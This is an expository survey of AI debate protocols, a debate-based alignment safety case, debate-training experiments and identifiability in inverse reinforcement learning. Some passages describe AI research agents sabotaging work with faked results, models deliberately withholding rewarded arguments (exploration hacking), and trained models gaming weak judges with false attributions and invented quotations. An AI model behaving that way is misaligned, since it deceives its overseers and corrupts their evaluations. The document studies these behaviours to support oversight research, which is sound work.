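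In this protocol, Alice divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If ρ for this step is above a preset limit, Bob points this out and Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues with it, until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a topic support a statistical assumption, and she lists 66 that she says do. If her claim about the majority is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 don't belong on her list. Checking one listed paper at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding an error. Eleven independent checks have at least a 96% chance of finding one.

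If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single wrong report makes the claim false. Checking one of those 50 papers at random would find the error only one time in 50, and Bob would have to check them all to be certain. He therefore objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses, even if all 50 papers do support the assumption.

For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights, ρ, as small as possible while ensuring that every set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 for each is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Bob then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's errors change the conclusion, the chance that he picks a false subclaim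 is at least 1/ρ, however she has arranged them.

The chance of catching a false claim over d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions catch a false claim 95% of the time. That is many questions for one answer, but checking an entire argument with 99 subclaims at each step would take more than nine billion.

The guarantee holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. For a simple rule such as a majority, an ordinary computer program could calculate the weights and draw the random numbers, so the protocol hardly needs a second AI. This makes it similar to the single-prover proofs of Chen, Kalai and Xi. Li and colleagues show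 that the robustness those proofs require is the special case of low sensitivity in which all the weights are equal.

They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose an argument has five levels, every step has a sensitivity ρ of at least 4, and the questions at the ends of its branches are all different. Any checker that is right 95% of the time must then put at least 922 questions to human judgment. This holds even if the checker sees the whole argument, has an honest Bob to help, and can question Alice at any length. The judge in doubly-efficient debate may answer only one question, but this doesn't contradict the bound. The bound also counts the questions Bob puts to human judgment, and Bob has to go through the whole argument.

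The proof works by changing the human's answers to a few questions the checker is unlikely to ask. This is possible only because a black box can give any combination of answers. Real judgments are related, so a lawyer who accepts one clause will usually accept another that differs by a comma. A protocol that used such regularities might need far fewer questions, as the algebraic methods do when the oracle is a polynomial. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. They too doubt that the techniques behind IP = PSPACE can be adapted to human judgment, but some weaker assumption about people might be enough.

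### What a safety case needs besides the theorem

Even a perfect protocol would be only one part of an argument that an AI system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out the rest for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results. They had prover-estimator debate in mind, which was still unpublished. Besides a proof that the protocol works, a developer would need evidence for several other claims:

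- Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies. In particular, they are not holding back arguments that would earn more reward, a behaviour the sketch calls exploration hacking.
- The people who judge the final questions, and the models that imitate them during training, do not make too many systematic errors.
- Breaking questions into subclaims leads to the truth. It might not if a debater uses a word in different senses in different branches, or if the truth rests on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument.
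- Small errors in the subclaims do not change the answers to most of the questions that matter.
- The agent does not get worse after training, which the developers try to ensure by continuing to debate its outputs and retrain it while it works.
- A few bad actions cannot do serious harm.

The last claim addresses the worry that an AI might choose when to fail. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and the other claims limit bad actions to 0.1%, or ten. The safety case assumes the worst, that all ten serve the same plan. The agent still cannot carry out effective sabotage if that takes fifty bad actions, but the argument fails if five are enough or if the agent can spread a plan over several runs.

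Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques are good enough to make the case convincing, and they name the lack of guarantees against exploration hacking as a major gap. When UK AISI posted the sketch online, one commenter argued that this gap contains most of the alignment problem. If an AI withholds a password that would earn it a higher reward, no realistic amount of trial and error will produce the password by chance, so training may never show that the AI is withholding it. A general method for getting an AI to reveal everything that people could verify would be almost as valuable as alignment itself, and perhaps as hard to find. The sketch requires less than this, though nobody knows how much less, because it covers only systems that are not extremely superhuman.

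### When the judge is systematically wrong

Random errors in human judgment should average out over many debates, but systematic errors do not, and a debater can learn to exploit them. In 2025 Irving, then at UK AISI, proposed dropping the assumption that people are always right and assuming instead that they are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of questions no larger than this fraction and may change the human's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited power, Alice can then win exactly when some argument holds up no matter which answers Bob changes. The drawback is similar to that of stability, since Bob can also defeat true arguments that depend on a few answers.

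Irving points out that the rule is incomplete unless it specifies which set of questions the fraction refers to. Suppose people are wrong about one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters don't have to ask a normal mix of questions, so they could learn to end every debate with one that people get wrong, and the judge would then be wrong every time. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume how often people answer those questions correctly.

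Commenters asked how anyone could choose ε without correct answers to compare with. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers, so their disagreements with ordinary judges could help in choosing ε. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little. This would give developers as much protection as they can get while keeping the protocol useful, but it wouldn't show that the protection is sufficient.

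The problem is worst for questions that nobody has considered before, where people have to fall back on philosophical reasoning, which is slow. In the discussion of the safety case, Wei Dai, who wrote *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, worried that debates would push judges towards such questions. Irving suggested formalising part of the subject. People could check a formal specification using the kinds of question they answer well, and debates could then rely on it where human judgment is weak.

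Dai objected that nobody can quickly become confident in a formal answer to a philosophical question. His examples were decision theory (the study of rational choice) and Solomonoff induction (an idealised method of prediction that favours simple hypotheses). In both cases, people found flaws in formal proposals that had looked good at first when they examined them more closely.

The UK AISI side replied that these theories have lasted as Newtonian physics has. They are wrong in some cases but useful across a large domain, and people can often recognise a theory's limits before they have a better one. A debater could then argue that a question lies outside the domain where the current theory is reliable, and the system would decline to answer. This would limit what people could get from the AI, and it would work only if they could manage within that limit.

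Dai answered that people can see that these theories fail on some questions but cannot formally specify where they are right. An AI that used Newtonian physics instead of human judgment for every physics question would do badly, especially if it had adversaries. The physics comparison seems to support Dai's point. Physicists can say at which speeds and energies they have tested Newton's laws, but there is no similar scale for how far an ethical or philosophical question is from familiar ones. The reply is more convincing for technical research, where many questions do not depend on philosophy.

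### Training debaters against a weak judge

Several experiments have tested parts of this theory, though usually with much simpler debates than those in the theorems. In the experiment closest to the theory, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models by reinforcement learning in the prover-estimator game itself, using checkable questions about long texts. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. This bears on whether training in practice finds the strategies that the theorem proves exist.

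*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) uses a game without recursion. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob writes a short critique, and a judge decides whether Alice's final answer is right. One model, of the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both debaters and learns from the verdicts, while the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, does not learn. The researchers also trained Alice without Bob, using only the judge's verdicts, and trained another version on the correct answers. In the debate version and the version without Bob, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

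Without Bob, the model soon learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, or scoring better without doing the task better. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of Alice's solutions included comments falsely attributed to the judge or Bob. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up after reaching its peak.

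| What the model learned from | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is small and comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one. The statistics also treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The lasting accuracy matters more because developers who don't know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

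These results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive, used bold text, and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The limits also keep Bob from properly explaining a subtle error. This kind of exploitation does not arise in the theorems, because an oracle's answers do not depend on an argument's length or emphasis.

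The experiment mainly tests whether competition rewards correct answers when the judge is fallible, and the result is encouraging for problems of this kind. It does not test stability or obfuscated arguments, because the judge reads Alice's whole solution. It also shows that Alice's answers can improve without the debaters becoming honest. Some of Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but Bob earned reward only when Alice lost, and by the end of training Bob rarely conceded.

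When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, Bob began to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply to the critique made up for much of this. In another test, they rewarded Bob for leading the usual judge to the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. A version of Bob that classified solutions directly learned the task reasonably well, but the version that had to convince the judge improved slowly. The guarantees for honest debaters assume that a judge will accept a good argument when it sees one, which this judge often failed to do.

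Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and, according to Kenton and colleagues, got a less favourable result. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse. The model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, could already solve most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. The two experiments also differ in their judges, problems and training methods, so it is hard to say which difference explains the less favourable result. Together, they suggest that answers can improve without the judge becoming more reliable, and that it takes careful design to achieve both.

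### Human judges and model judges

Other experiments leave the debaters untrained and test whether reading a debate helps the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better when the judge was above a certain level of ability, which is relevant to how much weaker than the debaters a judge can be.

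Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people and eight AI models as judges. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. About half of the people started with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again. The researchers divided the people among five conditions, and in four of them the final choice was between the same two statements:

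| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant. Part of it may come from the low starting point, since a debate that left people guessing at random would have raised accuracy to 50%. But accuracy rose in all three groups that read a debate on the same question and fell slightly under consultancy, so the debates probably helped. The later discussions added little. Combining individual choices in a confidence-weighted vote gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%.

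This is moderate evidence for the assumption that true claims have an advantage with human judges, at least when the debaters haven't been trained to persuade them. But people are still far from being an oracle, since even the best method was wrong about a third of the time on questions with two possible answers.

Reading the debates had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Claude Sonnet 4's instructions included a false general belief, debate reduced its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. In panels of three copies of this model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it in 26% of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it in only 18%. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected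 wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones.

The safety case relies on a model that imitates human judges, because people could not judge every debate in a long training run. Carro and colleagues did not train their models to imitate people, so a model that imitates people better might behave differently. But a developer cannot assume that a protocol will help this model just because it helps people. Somebody would have to test the model on the same debates, including debates between AI systems that have learned to win.

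## Reward learning as an inverse problem: what behaviour can reveal

Debate and interactive proofs leave a person, or a model that imitates one, to answer the final questions about what is good. Another approach is to use people's behaviour to infer what they want, and then build a machine that pursues it.

Reward learning is an inverse problem. A forward problem is to calculate effects from causes, such as the X-ray image that a body of known density would produce. The inverse problem is to work out the body's density from the image. In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave three conditions for a problem to be well posed: a solution exists, there is only one, and small changes in the data change it only slightly. Inverse problems often don't meet these conditions. A single X-ray image shows how much of each ray the body absorbed but not where along the ray, so many different bodies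 could have produced it. CT scanners get around this by taking images from many angles.

In reward learning, the hidden cause is a reward function and the visible effect is a policy. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of finding the reward function an agent is maximizing, given its policy and assuming it acts optimally in a known environment. They hoped to use this to explain human and animal behaviour and to teach machines tasks that people can demonstrate but can't easily score. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman had asked a similar question about simple control systems in 1964.

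Reward learning relies on a behavioural model, an assumed rule linking what a person wants to what they do, much as a CT scanner relies on the physics of X-rays. Suppose for now that this model is correct and the observer has unlimited data. Even then, the reward function usually isn't identifiable, meaning that the data don't determine it uniquely.

### A solution always exists

A reward function that gives the same reward for everything makes every policy optimal. Hadamard's first condition, that a solution exists, therefore holds for any behaviour, but this solution does not explain the behaviour.

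Ng and Russell worked out which other reward functions fit. If rewards depend only on the state, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state, and P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. A reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore requires the policy to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. Setting every reward to zero always satisfies it.

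Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to the reward for every state, doesn't change behaviour in any environment. Other ambiguity comes from a lack of evidence. A commuter who always takes the train shows that they prefer it to the bus, but not by how much, or what they would do if the bus were faster.

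People who sometimes make the worse choice reveal more about their rewards than people who never do. Much of the later work assumes that an agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to λ times the entropy of its choices. The agent then chooses by the logistic choice rule with temperature λ, applied to the long-run value of each action. Under this rule, a constant reward would make the agent choose completely at random, so any regular preference rules out a constant reward. If λ is known, the choice frequencies also determine how much the actions differ in value. If λ is unknown, strong preferences with a lot of noise look the same as weak preferences with little noise. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets the temperature to 1 and measures rewards in those units.

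### Potential shaping

A more troublesome ambiguity comes from a result that was meant to help designers. Machines often learn faster if they get extra rewards for making progress, but such hints can change what they learn to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which hints are safe. Assign any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state. For every step from a state s to a state s′, the reward can then change to

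R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without any change in which policies are optimal. Apart from rescaling, no other change is safe unless the designer knows more about the environment.

In one example, a commuter gets 1 point for every hour that ends at home and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 0 for home and 10 for the office.

| What the commuter does for an hour | True reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
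|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Go to the office | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Go home | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| Stay at the office | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

The added terms cancel over a round trip from home, although the shaped rewards seem to describe somebody who loves going to the office and hates going home. The commuter gains an extra 9 at once and loses 10 an hour later, which counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9 after discounting. The terms also cancel if the commuter goes to the office and stays there, because losing 1 point an hour forever is worth −10 on arrival and −9 an hour earlier, when the commuter gains the extra 9.

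Over any n steps, the potentials in between cancel in pairs and leave γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). As n grows, this approaches −Φ(first state), which the commuter's actions don't affect. Both sets of rewards therefore make staying at home the best policy.

Without the penalty for leaving the office, a machine could keep travelling back and forth, collecting the 9 points each time it arrived. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that did not come from a potential.

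The theorem implies that nobody who watches this commuter in this environment can tell the true rewards from the shaped ones, however long they watch. This is true even if the commuter's choices are logistic, because shaping shifts the long-run values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, and logistic choices depend only on the differences between those values.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains unknown. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. A policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 unknown rewards and 80 known quantities, so 20 numbers remain free. They can be any long-run values v(s), and for each choice of v exactly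 one reward function produces the observed policy:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state.

A reward function therefore exists for every policy that gives each action some probability, however senseless the policy is. The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward the logarithm of the policy. If λ is 1 and the commuter stays home 73% of the time, staying gets a reward of −0.31 and leaving gets −1.31. An agent with these rewards would imitate the commuter perfectly, but we would learn from the rewards only that the commuter likes doing what the commuter usually does.

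### What a second environment adds

A second commuter has the same tastes but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. Staying at home is still best under the true rewards. Under the shaped rewards, though, staying at home forever is worth 2, while going to the office and staying there is worth 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 8. If the second commuter stays at home, the shaped rewards must be wrong.

No set of potentials produces the table's added terms at a discount factor of 0.5, so these terms would not fool an observer who sees both commuters. Getting the table's 0 for staying at home requires a potential of 0 there, and getting −1 for staying at the office requires a potential of 2. Going to the office would then add 0.5 × 2 = 1, but the table lists 9. In this example, only adding the same constant to every reward goes unnoticed at both discount factors.

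Cao and colleagues proved this in general for two agents with the same reward function and entropy-regularised behaviour, whose discount factors or transition probabilities differ. Their condition concerns functions w and u that assign a number to each state. Suppose that the equation

w(s) − γ₁E₁[w(s′)] = u(s) − γ₂E₂[u(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only if w or u is constant. In other words, no change to the rewards except adding a constant counts as shaping in both environments. Then either no reward function fits both agents, or the one that does is unique up to adding a constant. As with CT images, the second view has to come from a different enough angle. The theorem also makes Hadamard's first condition informative again. If no reward function fits both agents, then their tastes differ or the behavioural model is wrong.

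Two environments can satisfy the condition and still be too similar to recover the reward accurately in practice. With the two commuters, the calculation divides by the difference between their discount factors. The same error in the measured choices therefore distorts the inferred reward roughly 40 times as much with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 as with 0.9 and 0.5. Hadamard's third condition, stability, therefore matters even with a perfect behavioural model.

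A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Choices near the end of the day depend mostly on immediate rewards, while earlier choices also depend on what comes later. Cao and colleagues show when observing both kinds of choices is enough, assuming that the rewards stay the same over time and the observer knows the value of the final state. Observing both is not enough if the person has to alternate between two groups of states. For example, if the commuter had to change places every hour, adding c points to each hour that starts at home and subtracting c/γ from each hour that starts at the office would not change the commuter's choices.

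Amin and Singh had earlier studied agents that always act optimally. They showed that an experimenter who can freely choose the transition probabilities needs only a small number of environments to find the rewards up to scale and a constant. When only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy. A psychologist can change a mouse's environment by rebuilding a maze, but changing people's environments is much harder.

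### When the ambiguity matters

An observer may not need the exact reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group reward functions first by the data they would produce and then by the result they would give in the intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result. In the commuter example, the true and shaped rewards produce the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9, so either can be used to find the best policy there. At 0.5 they lead to different policies, so the choice between them matters.

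The classes depend on the kind of data. Leaving aside rewards for steps that cannot happen, unlimited data leave the following open:

| Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Logistic choices between actions | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Logistic comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Nothing |
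| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | The scale, and in some environments more |

When people make errors in comparing two options, the frequency of those errors shows how close the options are in value, whereas error-free comparisons may show only their order. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 to one person and 0, 2 and 3 to another. Both people rank the outcomes the same way, but only the first should prefer an even gamble between the worst and the best, worth 1.5 on average, to the middle outcome. The advantage of noisy data depends on the errors following the logistic rule exactly, which people's errors may not do.

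Within a single environment, most of these ambiguities are harmless. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that any reward function that explains logistic choices also gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, if the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The logarithm of the policy is one such reward function. An exact reward function becomes necessary when the environment or the discount factor changes, or when someone wants the rewards to describe what the person values.

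Developers usually want a machine to do more than copy what a person did in the same situation, and the ambiguity can then be severe. Suppose a system has learned the shaped rewards and stores them by place and action, so that taking the train from home earns 9 points. Then the train drivers go on strike, and anyone who tries to take the train ends up back at home. The stored rewards still give 9 points for each attempt and 1 for staying at home, so a machine that maximizes them would try to take the train every hour.

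Storing the rewards by starting point and destination would avoid this, since an hour that starts and ends at home would earn 1 point either way. The shaping theorem holds for any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same. But this assumes that the reward depends only on the places. If it might also depend on the action, we can't infer the reward for a failed train journey from the data, because the data contain no failed journeys.

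Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. If the outcome probabilities for an action in some state differ even slightly between training and use, behaviour observed in training places no limit on the average reward that the learned function may assign to taking that action in that state in the new environment. A learning method may still produce a sensible guess, but the guess comes from the method's assumptions and not from the data.

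Good assumptions can help us learn a reward that remains useful when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount an experiment in which researchers taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk and then disabled two of its legs. The robot learned to crawl using a reward learned by a method that separates the reward from a shaping potential. A method designed to imitate the original behaviour failed completely. The proof that this separation works assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the outcome of each action is certain.

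### The same problem in economics

Economists began working on nearly the same problem in the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. John Rust, a founder of the field, studied when a maintenance manager replaced bus engines. The aim of such work is usually to predict how people would respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data show little about what a lower tax would do. Rust and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would benefit most citizens, increase revenue and cut emissions.

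In these models, a person always chooses the best action but knows things that the researcher does not, such as having a headache that day. If these hidden influences are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices look to the researcher exactly as if they came from the logistic rule. Rawat and Rust show that the equations for long-run value are also the same as in entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning. Under these assumptions, each problem reduces to the other, so theorems about what can be inferred from choices in one also hold in the other.

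The two fields still interpret the randomness differently, and this can matter for what a machine should do. Suppose two actions look equally good to an observer. In the economic model, having both available is worth 0.69λ more than having only one, because the person can take into account things the observer can't see, such as a headache. If a machine always picked the same action on the person's behalf, the person would lose this value. If the variation were just error, the machine would do no harm. Choice data cannot show which interpretation is right, however much there is, because both predict the same frequencies.

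Economists showed in the early 1990s, several years before the theorem on potential shaping, that choices do not identify rewards. Their usual remedy is an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward the researcher assumes, such as zero for doing nothing. This supplies exactly the n missing numbers. Later researchers brought anchors into inverse reinforcement learning, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the idea by letting the researcher fix the average reward over several actions instead of the reward for one. An ordinary classifier then estimates the policy, and regression recovers the rewards.

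Even a wrong anchor gives a unique answer. Suppose a researcher assumes that staying put is worth 0 both at home and at the office. The rewards that fit the first commuter are then −10 for going to the office and 10 for going home. Someone at the office then offers the commuter 3 points to stay an extra hour. At a discount factor of 0.9, the true and the anchored rewards both predict that the commuter accepts. At 0.5, the commuter really loses only 1 point by staying, so they should accept, but under the anchored rewards they lose 5, which predicts a refusal. Some predictions can therefore be correct even when the anchor is wrong, and Rawat and Rust cite work on identifying which ones.

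Economics and machine learning have borrowed estimation methods from each other. Economics contributed the idea of estimating the policy first and then calculating the rewards, which avoids solving the whole planning problem for every candidate reward function. Machine learning contributed neural networks and ways of learning long-run values directly from observed steps, without a model of the environment. A 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction drew on both fields, using a machine-learning method to handle the text of the chapters and an assumption from economics, that giving up on the story earns zero reward, to identify the readers' preferences.

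Van der Laan and colleagues provide a statistical theory for both fields, including confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the unseen rewards. Economists have long wanted such intervals, while machine-learning researchers have focused more on scale. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Recommending routes on roads people already use is a relatively easy task, because the environment changes little between learning and use.

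### Choosing where to watch

If learning from several environments helps, the next problem is choosing which ones to use, because demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory can easily change the friction of a surface but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that chooses the environments as it learns. It first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then requests each further demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most about what is still uncertain.

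They prove that after the first phase, the regret in the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. They also tested the method on small artificial environments with simulated experts. Each method received 100 demonstrations, drawn from up to ten environments that differed from each other to varying degrees. The researchers then measured the highest regret in 1,000 new environments:

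| Method | Highest regret |
|---|---|
| Choosing environments, without the first phase | 0.126 |
| Choosing environments, with the first phase | 0.136 |
| Cycling through all the environments | 0.196 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 0.200 |
| Learning a reward from one environment | 0.244 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred no better than plain copying, as the theory of ambiguity would suggest. Skipping the first phase gave the best results, although the proof requires that phase.

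In a second test, with 100 mazes, choosing the mazes without a first phase worked as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that none of the squares it could reach was better than the others.

For environments outside the available set, the bound on regret has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term covers differences in reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the available ones. Only a wider range of environments can shrink it, but if an AI has options that no person has ever had, nobody can demonstrate them.

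## Reward learning when the model of the human is unknown or wrong

Suppose somebody picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. Under the logistic choice rule, this fits a person who values tea 1 unit more than coffee and chooses with a temperature of 1, but it fits equally well if the gap is 10 units and the temperature is 10. If a machine knows from other evidence that a detour to buy tea reduces the person's utility by 5 units, the detour is worth making if the gap is 10 but not if it is 1. The same 73% also fits somebody who values coffee 1 unit more than tea but tends to choose what they like less, which corresponds to a temperature of −1.

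We can't calibrate a model of human behaviour the way designers calibrate a CT scanner. They know how matter absorbs X-rays, and they can check the scanner on objects whose density they have measured in other ways. We have no independent measurement of what people want, because we can only infer it from what they say and do.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the missing law a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function explain a person if applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy.

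Take a man who smokes a cigarette after every lunch. Perhaps he enjoys it more than anything else he could do then, or perhaps he would rather not smoke but is addicted. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function whatsoever can explain his behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns the policy he actually follows. They describe three degenerate explanations:

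| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and returns the observed policy | 0 for everything |
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Any explanation of a person's behaviour can also be reversed. If we negate the reward function and have the planner flip the sign of its input before planning, the two changes cancel. The predicted behaviour stays the same, but every preference attributed to the person becomes its opposite.

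Further observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A second environment can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but only if the observer knows the planner.

A machine that assumes nothing about the planner gains nothing from its data. Suppose it has to order a drink for somebody, and tea and coffee could each be worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that this holds generally: whatever the machine does, its expected regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function.

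### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They argue in three steps that this does not pick out the right explanation:

1. No explanation is much simpler than the policy it explains, because a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns the explanation into the policy.
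2. The degenerate explanations are hardly more complex than the policy. The fully rational one, for example, needs only the program for the policy, an instruction to award a point when an action matches it, and an instruction to take the action with the most points.
3. A reasonable explanation, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about when people make mistakes, contains information that the policy does not, so it is longer.

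If the policy takes a million bits and the extra instructions take at most 200, every explanation needs at least 999,800 bits and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,200. The degenerate ones are therefore at most 400 bits longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing an explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity also hardly distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite.

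The first two steps are proofs, at least for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short. The third is a conjecture. One argument for it is that a reasonable explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the prices people would pay, but it does not include how much of each price was a mistake. Judgments about what counts as a mistake also vary. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some people, after hearing an argument, change their minds about which choice in a gambling puzzle is rational.

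### How strong the argument is

The choice of programming language matters because someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But to design such a language, they would already have to know the right explanation.

Explanations of nearly equal length can also differ greatly in probability. The usual conversion from simplicity to probability halves the probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits is a factor of about a million. This weakens the claim that simplicity cannot distinguish an explanation from its reverse. However, the shorter explanation is not guaranteed to be right, since small differences in length depend on the description language.

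Another reply is that the same argument would rule out using simplicity in physics. The history of the universe can be split into laws and initial conditions in many ways, including one with a "law" that lists everything that happens. Yet simplicity seems to work in physics, perhaps because the shortest description of the history contains the real laws. If the shortest description of a person's behaviour likewise contains their real planner and reward function, the third step fails. But the degenerate explanations would still be almost as short, and the brain probably doesn't store a single reward function separately from everything else. The shortest description might be about neurons and not include what the person wants.

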